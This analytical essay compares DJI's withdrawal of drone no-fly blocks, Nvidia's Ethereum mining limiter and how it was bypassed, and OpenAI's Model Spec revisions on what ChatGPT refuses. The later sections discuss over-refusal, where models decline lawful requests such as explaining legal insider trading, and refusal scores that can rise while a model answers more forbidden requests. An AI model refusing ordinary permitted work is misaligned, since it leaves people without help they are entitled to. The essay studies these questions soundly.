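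A small study from Florida supports him. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, placed a radio receiver on a roof in Tampa for 19 days in early 2018. The receiver picked up signals between DJI drones and their controllers, and the researchers compared the flights with DJI's own zones. They analysed 258 detections from 77 drones:

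| Zone | Detections inside it |
|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 |
| Authorization | 2 |
| Enhanced warning | 129 |
| Warning | 227 |

A flight could be in more than one kind of zone. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing was effective only when it restricted the flight in some way. Half the detections were in places where the pilot should have had to acknowledge a warning before flying. DJI has since replaced its no-fly zones with this kind of warning.

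The comparison is imperfect because the researchers didn't estimate how many people would have flown in the restricted zones if they could, and a runway attracts fewer hobbyists than a suburb does. Many of the flights in warning zones were probably legal. The sample also covers only one city for less than three weeks. Even so, flying on after a warning may be reasonable near an airport, but over the runway it almost certainly means the pilot has misjudged the risk, and only a block would stop that pilot.

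### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, Peter Akemann drove to the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica and launched a drone to look at damage from the Palisades wildfire. He flew it more than 1.5 miles towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping plane sent by the government of Quebec, with two crew aboard, and made a hole about three inches by six in the left wing. The crew landed, but the plane had to stop fighting the fire for repairs, which cost at least $65,169, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

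AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identified the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reported that a judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in fines and restitution.

The crash happened under DJI's old system, although critics connected it with the announcement, and it mostly exposed that system's limits. The FAA had banned drone flights near the fires, and Welsh said DJI had put a zone over them too. Pilots could unlock this zone themselves, without waiting for a reviewer, because firefighters needed to fly their own drones there. Temporary zones also reached a drone only if its pilot had connected to the internet. Welsh therefore argued that a hard lock could have blocked the firefighters and still failed to stop sightseers.

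He has a point about wildfires, where the people with the best reason to fly are in the same place as the people who must be kept out. His argument is much weaker for a runway or the White House, which are fixed sites where few private pilots have a legitimate reason to fly.

The crash also revealed a gap in DJI's case for relying on Remote ID. Drones under 250 grams do not have to broadcast it, and Welsh told Hollister that this exemption was a matter for the FAA. DJI said it didn't know whether Akemann's drone had been broadcasting, but it helped the FBI by providing the buyer's email address and shipping information. Investigators found the pilot after the collision had already put a hole in the plane's wing.

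### What incident data can and cannot show

Reports of drones near aircraft were rising steeply long before DJI removed any zones. American pilots reported 238 sightings in 2014 and 650 by the summer of 2015. The FAA received 1,762 reports in 2016, an average of 147 a month, and an average of 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017, according to Wallace and colleagues. The rise doesn't show that geofencing failed, because the number of drones was also growing fast, the system covered only one manufacturer, and nobody knows how many more sightings there would have been without it.

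More careful measurements also show dangerous drone flights while the blocks were on. Researchers examined more than 1.8 million flights by piloted aircraft around Dallas-Fort Worth airport between August 2018 and July 2021, and found 24 cases in which a drone came within 500 feet of the aircraft, or about one in every 75,000 flights. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) reported that most happened within 1.5 miles of a runway's approach or departure zone, and that the researchers wanted to extend the drone exclusion zone at the ends of risky runways from about 1 mile to 3.5 miles. DJI moved in the opposite direction, away from larger zones.

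An FAA-sponsored study by ASSURE, a group of universities that researches drone safety, used receivers to pick up Remote ID broadcasts near several smaller airports between November 2023 and November 2024. The researchers tried to match the flights they detected in controlled areas with approvals from the FAA's automated system. They matched 179 of 335 flights at Daytona Beach in Florida and 121 of 376 at Terre Haute in Indiana. They could not tell whether the other pilots had permission by another route or none at all. DJI's zones were still in force at the time, but many of these flights were probably in areas that DJI had never blocked.

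ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) also casts doubt on sighting reports as a measure of safety. Over about ten years, people reported only 28 sightings near the three airports studied, and the places with the most drone flights did not reliably predict where those sightings occurred. A rise or fall in FAA sightings after January 2025 would therefore, on its own, be weak evidence about the effect of DJI's change. The study warns that removing geofencing raises safety concerns, but this is a judgement rather than a measured effect, because its data end before DJI removed geofencing in the United States.

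Figures from companies that sell drone detectors need similar caution. Dedrone counted more than 12,600 drones violating no-fly zones around American events in 2024, up 8% from 2023, according to Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI’s Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL*. Early figures for 2025 suggested a further rise. But violations were already rising while DJI's geofencing was in place, and counts also go up when a company installs more detectors.

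Individual accidents are no easier to interpret. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at around 3,000 feet on the approach to New York's JFK airport, according to ASIS International's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Inspectors found no damage to the plane. That is far above the 1,640-foot limit that Wallace and colleagues gave for DJI's drones in 2018, so the old zones might not have stopped the drone, if there was one.

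DJI said the earlier change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. If the reports about UK airports are right, Britain is a poor test of what happens when DJI stops blocking flights at airports. A year without such evidence is also weak reassurance about collisions, which are rare even when many people fly carelessly.

A better test would count DJI drones inside the former restricted zones before and after the change, and use other manufacturers' drones as a comparison. DJI made the change in different countries at different times, which would help separate its effect from the general growth in flying. Airports and government buildings would be the most useful sites. Prisons would be less useful for studying careless pilots, because smugglers already have a strong reason to disable the GPS.

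### Was DJI right to withdraw the blocks?

DJI said that pilots had become more aware of the rules, but it did not show that the danger had shrunk. The Tampa and ASSURE studies both found many flights that may have broken the rules. When The Verge asked whether DJI had carried out a risk analysis, the company described the history of geofencing, Remote ID and the European rollout but did not produce an analysis.

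The new tools replace only part of what the blocks did, because none of them stops a careless beginner from taking off beside a runway. The FAA's automated approvals are, however, a better way to decide who may fly than an application to a Chinese manufacturer, and its map is more accurate than DJI's was. Remote ID helps the authorities find a pilot if the drone is heavy enough to need it and someone has a receiver in range.

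DJI has a better answer to the charge that it was merely saving itself money. The blocks hindered people who had permission to fly, including emergency crews, and removing them helped those people. But DJI could have kept more of the protection. Its drones might have accepted the FAA's approvals directly, so that an authorised surveyor could take off at once while a tourist still couldn't. If that was too difficult, DJI could have kept hard blocks at a short list of sites. Welsh said the company considered keeping some areas but decided against it because this would still take responsibility away from the pilot. That is a reason of principle, unrelated to whether the blocks at those sites prevented accidents. The case for removing the blocks is good where lawful pilots often needed to fly, but poor at places like the White House.

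### Whether the threatened ban played a part

A law passed in December 2024 gave the US government a year to review whether DJI's products threatened national security. If no agency did the review, DJI would automatically be barred from launching new products in the country. DJI made the American change weeks later, a few days before Donald Trump's inauguration, and the timing raised suspicions. Some observers thought China was retaliating for the American ban on TikTok, though The Verge's reporter considered that a stretch. The reporter also wondered whether DJI wanted to remind Americans of what it had been doing for them voluntarily.

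DJI denied any link. It wrote that "Politics does not drive safety decisions at DJI" and that it had planned the change months earlier but delayed it to make sure the update worked. The order of events supports much of this. DJI started the change in Europe a year before it reached the United States, and later extended it to the rest of the world. It had also objected to strict geofencing since 2015. A company trying to persuade Washington that it was trustworthy would be unlikely to unlock the airspace above the White House, so the timing looks more like indifference to appearances than a negotiating tactic.

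The threatened ban could still have weakened DJI's reasons for keeping the safeguard. A vendor gains less from goodwill in a country that may soon shut it out, and several American security reviews had already failed to end suspicion of DJI. Its managers may have felt that keeping an expensive voluntary safeguard would earn them nothing, and nothing DJI has published rules this out. The threatened ban probably didn't cause the worldwide withdrawal, but DJI's denial isn't enough to show that the threat had no effect on when the company acted in the United States, or on its decision to leave no exceptions there. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones to its list of restricted equipment on national security grounds, UC ANR reported.

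## Nvidia's mining limiter and its fit with Nvidia's own sales

Nvidia's mining limiter cost the company very little, unlike DJI's no-fly zones, which annoyed customers and took more work to run every year. During the graphics card shortage of 2021, Nvidia could sell every card it made, so discouraging miners from buying some models lost it few sales, if any. Nvidia used the limiter to divide a market, making gaming cards less attractive to miners while selling miners a different product. The limiter was not a safety measure, because miners who bought gaming cards put nobody in danger, although gamers had to pay more or go without.

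The limiter is still worth studying because Nvidia faced a problem common to all limits on what a chip can do after its sale: the buyer has the chip and may have a financial reason to remove the limit.

### How the limiter worked

Ethereum then relied on *proof of work*, in which computers earn coins by competing to perform the calculations that verify transactions. Graphics cards were good at these calculations. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, estimated that one high-end RTX 3090 earned about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors before any reached the shops.

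The driver halved the RTX 3060's mining speed when it detected that the card was mining Ethereum. Ethereum mining is easy to tell apart from a game because it consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in the card's memory, according to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021). The driver also checked for signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor attached.

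To stop miners from altering the driver, the card checked that its driver and firmware carried Nvidia's digital signature. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that Nvidia first said nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then more cautiously described a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware.

The limiter's coverage had gaps from the start. Nvidia couldn't usefully extend it to cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using the old drivers. Wuebbling said the three models added in May 2021, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label on the box and in shop listings, since earlier cards with the same names mined at full speed. Nvidia left out the RTX 3090, whose $1,500 price made it a poorer investment for miners. The limiter slowed mining only for Ethereum and some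 similar currencies.

### A separate product for miners

On the day it announced the limiter, Nvidia also launched the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a mining card with no sockets for a monitor. Wuebbling presented the two as "tailored products" for customers with different needs. He said CMPs would not reduce the supply to gamers because they used chips that did not meet the specifications for gaming cards.

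The new cards were not especially good at mining. Smith and Cutress compared the fastest, the 90HX, with the RTX 3080 gaming card. The 90HX made 86 million calculations (megahashes) per second and used 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 made 98 million and used 224 watts. A miner could also sell a used gaming card to a gamer when mining stopped paying, but hardly anyone would want a used CMP. Smith and Cutress thought the cards made financial sense only if they were very cheap, or if miners couldn't get anything else.

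The CMP's poor resale value was an advantage for Nvidia. After an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold off their used cards, which competed with Nvidia's new ones. CMP cards would not cause another glut because nobody could use them for games. Selling a separate product also let Nvidia charge miners whatever they would pay without raising prices for gamers, and decide how many cards each group got. For these reasons, Smith and Cutress expected the CMP to have a more lasting effect than the limiter.

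Nvidia's mining-specific products sold fairly well at first. Nvidia reported $150 million in sales for the first quarter of 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021), and $266 million for the next quarter, which was still less than a tenth of its gaming revenue.

### The SEC's order on earlier mining sales

Nvidia had tried to separate miners from gamers before, in its 2018 fiscal year, which covered most of 2017. Ethereum's price rose from under $10 to nearly $800 that year. In a May 2022 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, found that Nvidia's senior managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers (SEC 2022). The company launched a line of mining processors, also called CMP, and marketed it to large mining operations.

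Many miners apparently bought gaming cards anyway. Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that mining was driving much of the demand. Employees' estimates also suggested that mining contributed significantly to the growth of gaming revenue, which rose 52% year over year in one quarter and 25% in the next. In its reports for those quarters, Nvidia told investors about the mining processors but not about mining's effect on gaming sales. The SEC concluded that the omission misled investors, who wanted to know how much of the growth would last if cryptocurrency prices fell. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

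The order is about disclosure and does not discuss the 2021 limiter. But it is good evidence of Nvidia's commercial aims, because the SEC based its account on what managers said inside the company. Those managers wanted to sell to miners, preferably through a separate product. The order also points to another advantage of a separate product, which is that Nvidia could count its CMP sales exactly but had no way to track which gaming cards went to miners.

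### How the limit failed

The limiter first failed in March 2021, when Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver without it, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale. Nvidia later said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*), and it had no expiry date.

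The damage was only partial because the driver ran on Windows, while most large miners used Linux, and some of the checks for mining rigs still worked. But Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could make about $5 a day in profit, enough to pay back its $329 list price in just over two months.

Nvidia repaired the limiter with driver 466.27 at the end of April. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown a tiny one-time fuse in each new card's chip to keep the card from using the faulty driver. The chip would then run only new firmware, which would reject old drivers. Game consoles use similar protection.

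Other programmers were meanwhile trying to bypass the limiter itself. Mining software soon recovered some of the lost speed, and some programs eventually recovered all of it, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*. Nvidia kept trying to restore the limit. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* reported that one later driver had fully re-enabled it, but the fix was "not foolproof".

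The limiter probably did little for gamers even while it worked. Smith and Cutress had predicted that miners would keep outbidding gamers as long as mining was profitable. TechPowerUp later judged that the limiter had not helped, and attributed the drop in card prices to falling cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining. Neither source measured how many cards the limiter had kept from miners, so it may have helped modestly.

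These failures are relevant to newer proposals to control AI chips, for instance by limiting what they can do or checking where they are. A signature check blocks forged software but doesn't protect against mistakes by the company that signs the software. Forbidden activity may also be harder to detect on AI chips, because a prohibited training run might look much like a permitted one, whereas Ethereum mining looked very different from a game. Miners worked hard to evade Nvidia's limit for a few dollars per card per day, and an AI developer might have far more to gain. But large AI systems need thousands of chips in one place, which makes their owners easier to find and inspect than people mining at home.

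### From shortage to surplus

In 2022 Nvidia went from a shortage of gaming cards to a surplus. The table combines figures from its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* and its *Form 8-K* (2022), a filing to investors that November. The last column covers all of Nvidia's products, including data centre chips.

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue | CMP revenue | Stock held at end of quarter |
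|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2021 | $3.06 billion | $266 million | $2.11 billion |
| 31 October 2021 | $3.22 billion | $105 million | $2.23 billion |
| 1 May 2022 | $3.62 billion | Nominal | $3.16 billion |
| 31 July 2022 | $2.04 billion | Nominal | $3.89 billion |
| 30 October 2022 | $1.57 billion | Nominal | $4.45 billion |

Demand from miners was already falling by the spring. CMP sales had shrunk to almost nothing, and Nvidia told investors it expected mining to contribute less to sales of gaming cards. Gaming revenue then fell 44% in one quarter. On 8 August Nvidia (2022) warned that its total revenue for the quarter would be about $6.7 billion instead of the $8.1 billion it had forecast, mainly because of gaming. Its finance chief explained in Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* that the company had helped distributors adjust their prices, partly to prepare for a new generation of cards.

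Nvidia took a charge of $1.22 billion that quarter because it no longer expected enough demand for its inventory and for the supplies it had on order. It said the charge related mainly to data centres and gaming but gave no figure for each. About $570 million was for inventory it already held, and most of the rest was for purchases it had committed to but no longer needed. The $702 million charge it took the next quarter came largely from weaker demand for data centre chips in China, so it is weak evidence about unsold gaming cards.

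It is unclear how much of the fall in gaming sales was due to miners. Nvidia blamed general economic conditions and said it could not accurately measure the effect of mining.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to *proof of stake*, which verifies transactions without mining. The switch, known as the Merge, left miners with cards they no longer needed, and many sold them. Nvidia acknowledged in November that the Merge might have increased second-hand sales and reduced demand for some of its new products, particularly cheaper ones. The company had hoped to avoid this by steering miners towards the CMP.

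### Driver 522.25

About four weeks after the Merge, users found that driver 522.25 had removed the limit. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that a new Linux driver had done the same, and that Nvidia had made no official statement. Several people measured the difference:

| Card | Speed with the limiter | Speed with the new driver | Source |
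|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 20–25 MH/s | 47 MH/s | TechRadar (limited), Digital Trends (new driver) |
| RTX 3080 Ti | About 56 MH/s | 112 MH/s | TechPowerUp |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 75 MH/s | Over 103 MH/s | PC Gamer |

The limited speed for the RTX 3060 comes from TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. The 56 MH/s figure is half the new speed, because the card's owner reported that the speed had doubled. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a rise of only 37% in the website's own test. That test used different software and mined Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that still relied on proof of work. The test software may already have been recovering some of the lost speed.

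Nvidia had been more open when it tightened the limit. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that the release notes for the April 2021 driver said it "updates the hash limiter". Nvidia may not have deliberately left the removal out of the notes for driver 522.25. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce 522.25 Driver Analysis* described Nvidia's release notes as disorganised and said they often left out changes.

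### Why Nvidia removed the limit

Nvidia may have removed the limiter because it no longer had a purpose, or because Nvidia had many unsold cards and wanted miners to buy them. TechPowerUp called the removal a "last-ditch effort to clear inventory", though it doubted that sales would improve. PC Gamer thought the inventory explanation made little sense, and Digital Trends left the question open.

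The timing makes the second explanation tempting. Nvidia had too much stock and was introducing a new generation of cards. Driver 522.25 added support for the first of them, the RTX 4090. Lifting the limit cost Nvidia almost nothing, so even a small chance of extra sales might have been reason enough to do it.

But Nvidia had few miners left to sell to, and miners were selling their own cards. PC Gamer calculated that a card using 300 watts would need to reach about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic, nearly six times the rate of PC Gamer's unlocked RTX 3080 Ti. Nvidia would also have had a better chance of attracting miners in August, when it already knew about the surplus and people could still mine Ethereum. Instead, it kept the limit until after the Merge and didn't announce the removal, though it probably would have if it had been trying to win miners back.

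The August comparison isn't conclusive. Miners could already get around the limiter by then, so Nvidia might not have sold many more cards by removing it. Selling to miners just before the Merge would also have put even more used cards on the market a few weeks later, competing with Nvidia's new ones.

The two explanations also overlap. Nvidia had said it wanted scarce cards to reach gamers, and once there were plenty of cards, a miner who bought one no longer deprived a gamer of it. Even if Ethereum mining had continued, the surplus would have removed the limiter's stated purpose and made miners welcome customers again.

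On balance, Nvidia probably removed the limiter because it had become useless, and removing it was justified. The shortage was over and Ethereum mining had stopped, and outsiders could confirm both. But the limiter never faced strong commercial pressure. In 2021 Nvidia could sell gamers any card that miners turned down, and by October 2022 hardly any miners were buying. The pressure was greatest in the summer of 2022, when cards were piling up and Ethereum mining was still slightly profitable for some people. Nvidia kept the limiter then, but removing it would probably have gained few sales.

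## What AI models refuse, and pressure from users

Unlike Nvidia's limiter, AI models' refusals come under commercial pressure every day. A chatbot that declines a harmless request annoys the user, who can ask a rival chatbot within seconds.

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its rules on which requests its models should decline, so outsiders can track how a rule changes. Since 2024 the company has relaxed several rules about speech and taste and tightened others about weapons and mental health.

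### From a written rule to a refusal

The rules are part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to use the first version as guidance for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff usually describe behaviour in the Spec up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind a new rule, or accidentally teach the model something that contradicts it, so a new Spec is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed.

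A model's behaviour can also change while the rules stay the same. In June 2025 OpenAI updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of answers. The company's automated monitoring then detected more flagged content, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI can change some behaviour without retraining by using a *system message*, an instruction it adds to a conversation, which the user may never see. In January 2026 it updated one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It can also pass a conversation to a different model. For a time in 2025 it sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering. That October it updated the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations equally well, and began sending them there instead.

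A model cannot always detect misuse. Under every version of OpenAI's Model Spec, it should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods, although a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI treats the thief's question as misuse by the user and may act against the account. It handles spam and scams similarly, because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards.

These layers change at different speeds. OpenAI can block a type of request or suspend an account at once, but it has to retrain a model to change its behavior reliably. The Spec is the slowest to change, and rewriting it requires approval from several departments. It is also the only layer that outsiders can read in full.

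### How OpenAI rewrote its rules

The tone changed most in February 2025, when OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) endorsed "intellectual freedom" and said that no idea was "inherently off limits" for discussion, as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. Instructions for building a bomb remained forbidden. The table compares the first Spec with the versions of February and October 2025.

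| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica | Decline, along with other content unsuitable for work | Decline explicit material, except where the context makes it appropriate | Same rule, but OpenAI can override it with a system message |
| Dangerous instructions | Give none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Give no detailed steps for any illicit or harmful activity | Same rule, which no message can override |
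| Political persuasion | Inform people without trying to change their minds | Write general persuasion, but don't target particular people or groups | Same |
| Text the user supplies | Never refuse to translate or analyse it | Comply within limits, and never with sexual content about minors | Same |
| Self-harm | Don't encourage it | Don't encourage it | Don't encourage it, or delusions or mania |
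| Song lyrics under copyright | Decline | Decline | Decline, and offer to discuss the song |

One example shows how the erotica rule loosened. All three versions include a request for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train. In May 2024, the right answer was a one-line refusal. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in February accepted either a refusal or a non-explicit story. By October, the only right answer was the non-explicit story, with a sentence explaining what the model had left out.

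Other parts of the February rewrite were stricter than the original. The first Spec required the model to "never refuse" to transform or analyse text the user supplied, even if another rule would have barred the result. The new one limited this exception. The rule on dangerous instructions, which had covered only weapons of mass destruction, now covered "detailed, actionable steps" for anything illicit or likely to hurt people, with no exception for historical or educational questions.

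The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also noticed that OpenAI had narrowed its rule about the law. The earlier rule barred the model from promoting or facilitating illegal activity, while the new one barred it only from breaking the law itself. A separate rule still forbade helping users with illicit behaviour, so comparing the two legal rules alone would exaggerate the change.

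In September 2025 OpenAI divided its strictest rules into two levels. No message, even from OpenAI, can override a "root" rule. Developers and users can't override a "system" rule either, but OpenAI can do so for some products or users, for instance based on age. In the version of the rules that OpenAI (2025) published in October, the rule on dangerous instructions is at the root level and the rule on erotica is at the system level. OpenAI could therefore permit erotica for adults without rewriting the rule.

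OpenAI also changed how its models refuse requests. In the first Spec, it asked for refusals that were one sentence long and never preachy. Since September 2025, it has preferred what it calls *safe completion*, in which the model explains what it won't do and offers something safer. If a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model now offers to discuss how engineers plan remote activation in ordinary products. This is more useful to a curious student than a flat refusal, but OpenAI has to judge how much general engineering the model can explain without helping a bomber.

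The latest version, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), reorganised the rules around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. It keeps "firm safety boundaries" and drops much of the detailed advice on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it line by line with the previous version and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". The main loosening of the written rules therefore dates from February 2025.

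### Warnings that disappeared, and some that came back

Around the same time, OpenAI removed notices in ChatGPT telling users they had entered sensitive territory. heise's *Model Specs* reported the removal alongside the new Spec, but removing the notices did not by itself permit any new answers. ChatGPT still called lizard people and a flat earth conspiracy narratives when heise asked about them.

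OpenAI has kept reducing this kind of friction. In response to user feedback, its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupted conversations. Like DJI's dismissable warnings, a chatbot's caveats are easy to display and ignore, but they irritate users each time they appear, which can be many times a day.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced warnings for a much narrower purpose, child safety. The new measures interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* lists temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT among them. A pause is a much stronger safeguard than the old notices because the user can't click it away.

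### Adult content, announced and postponed

OpenAI has discussed allowing erotica since its first Spec. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reported in May 2024 that the company was considering adult material "in age-appropriate contexts" but had ruled out deepfakes. In the February 2025 Spec, OpenAI noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode".

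Interest in adult content was high. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread asking whether the new Spec meant ChatGPT would offer it had 94,443 views, while four other threads with the same tag had between 248 and 549. The popular thread had only 18 replies, however, and many of its readers may just have been curious.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would allow erotica for adults, and users expected it in December. One user complained in a forum post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* that ChatGPT still insisted it would never produce explicit content. The refusals did continue, though a model's statements about its own future rules are poor evidence of what the company will do.

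That December, OpenAI added stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17, which it described in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. It repeatedly delayed the adult option. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the option had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

The delay shows that companies don't always drop restrictions as soon as customers ask. Users wanted the feature, OpenAI's chief executive had publicly promised it, and a system message could override the rule against it. But OpenAI first had to keep minors out. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was using age detection to move under-18s into a more restrictive version of ChatGPT. The same technology could let OpenAI be more permissive with adults, but it introduced the restrictions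 for teenagers first.

OpenAI also risks far more by giving a child an explicit story than by refusing one to an adult. An adult who is refused gets annoyed or cancels a subscription, but giving a child such a story could lead to a lawsuit and badly damage public trust. The possible penalty, *L*, is much larger for this feature than for a blunt answer about politics, so the same amount of user pressure achieves less.

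### Where the pressure came from

User annoyance is the best-documented reason for loosening restrictions on AI models. In its notes on GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI says tone and caveats determine whether ChatGPT feels "helpful or frustrating". Before the February 2025 Spec, it also ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said their views influenced some changes but did not yet represent the wider public.

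The effect of competition is harder to trace in the documents, although OpenAI clearly believes that restrictions drive customers away. The October 2025 Spec gives wide freedom to developers who build products on OpenAI's models, because it says those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That passage is about OpenAI's business customers, but OpenAI sells a chatbot in the same market. heise described one rival, xAI's Grok, as having virtually no guard rails, though xAI later got into trouble over Grok's sexualised images.

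Mowshowitz disagrees with the view that competition has made refusals pointless. He quotes Michael Roe, who argued that open-weight models had overtaken most of the Spec because everyone now has a model that will tell them whatever they ask. Mowshowitz replied that he doubted open models were as capable as closed ones, and that a company should want its own product to avoid harm whatever else is available. The first point matters more for dangerous knowledge, because if the best closed model can give better help than any free one, its refusals still withhold help that users can't get from a free model.

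Politics may also have influenced the February 2025 Spec, which appeared less than a month after Donald Trump returned to office, while conservatives were accusing technology companies of bias. heise linked OpenAI's new language to Silicon Valley's attempts to get closer to Trump. It noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised more freedom of expression, and that Meta was paying Trump $25 million to settle a dispute over blocking his accounts. However, Meta's change concerned what people could post on its social networks, not what its AI models would refuse.

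The timing makes political influence plausible, but it can't explain the whole shift, because OpenAI already wanted its models to refuse less often. In May 2024, six months before the election, it was telling them to take an objective point of view, avoid preaching and assume good intentions. It was also considering whether to allow adult content, which conservatives had not been demanding. Politics may have affected how prominently OpenAI announced its commitment to free expression, and perhaps when.

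One stated goal of OpenAI's Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The first version aimed to "reflect well on OpenAI" by respecting social norms and the law. Mowshowitz preferred the older aspiration but found the new wording honest. That wording also amounts to a public admission that OpenAI weighs refusals partly by how they affect the company.

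### Did the refusals prevent any harm?

Developers argue that many refusals frustrated lawful users without stopping anyone dangerous. The Spec's examples of mistakes make this plausible. They include refusing to explain legal insider trading, find a mayor's office phone number or answer a factual question about sex, and lecturing someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In each case the information is lawful, and anyone could get it elsewhere.

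OpenAI makes this argument most carefully when it discusses text that the user supplies. Someone who asks for a translation of an offensive passage already has the passage, so translating it adds little risk, and ordinary translation software could do the same. OpenAI gives a different example for cases where a lawful user and a criminal want the same thing. A security company might need sample phishing emails to train a filter, and a scammer could send the same emails to victims. Refusing both requests stops the scammer only if he can't produce the emails another way.

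But OpenAI doesn't apply the argument consistently. Under the October 2025 rules, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb if someone simply asks, but refuse if the person says they are building the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy. The formula is in any school geometry book, so the bomber can get it anyway. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced such a plan would be "an implicit endorsement", which is a defensible reason to refuse but is unrelated to preventing harm.

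The argument is weakest where AI provides something people can't easily get elsewhere. People have long written persuasive speeches for general audiences, and the Spec permits them. A model that wrote each voter a different message, aimed at that voter's fears, would do something few campaigns could afford to do by hand. OpenAI kept its ban on targeted political manipulation and cited its models' growing ability to persuade as the reason for caution.

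All of this rests on reasoning about what users could find elsewhere. OpenAI has not published a count of harms before and after it relaxed a rule, which would be much better evidence. The lack of a count hardly matters for insults and erotic stories, where the possible harm is small, but it matters more for political persuasion or medical advice, where small effects on individuals could add up across a very large number of conversations.

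### What a refusal rate can show

A single refusal rate is a poor measure of whether a model has become less safe, because it can fall when the model stops declining harmless requests or when it starts answering dangerous ones. A good test measures refusals of harmless and dangerous requests separately.

OpenAI uses a broader measure, how often a model follows its Model Spec. In February 2025 it reported significant improvement on a set of difficult prompts over its best system from May 2024. It believed most of the gain came from better training, but acknowledged that rule changes might explain some of it.

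Suppose a test has 100 requests, of which the rules permit 60 and forbid 40. An old model answers 40 of the permitted requests and declines all the forbidden ones, so it scores 80. A new model answers 55 of the permitted requests but declines only 36 of the forbidden ones, so it scores 91. The score rises by 11 points even though the number of forbidden requests answered rises from zero to four.

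The rules also affect the old model's score. If the company had recently permitted ten requests that the old model declines, that model would have scored 90 under the previous rules and would lose ten points under the new ones without having changed.

OpenAI released a larger public test in March 2026, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec. The test is meant to cover as many of the document's claims as possible with a small number of examples. This makes it good for finding rules that a model has misunderstood, but less suited to detecting a gradual change in how closely a model follows one rule, because models that decline 90% and 95% of dangerous requests could easily get the same result on a handful of questions.

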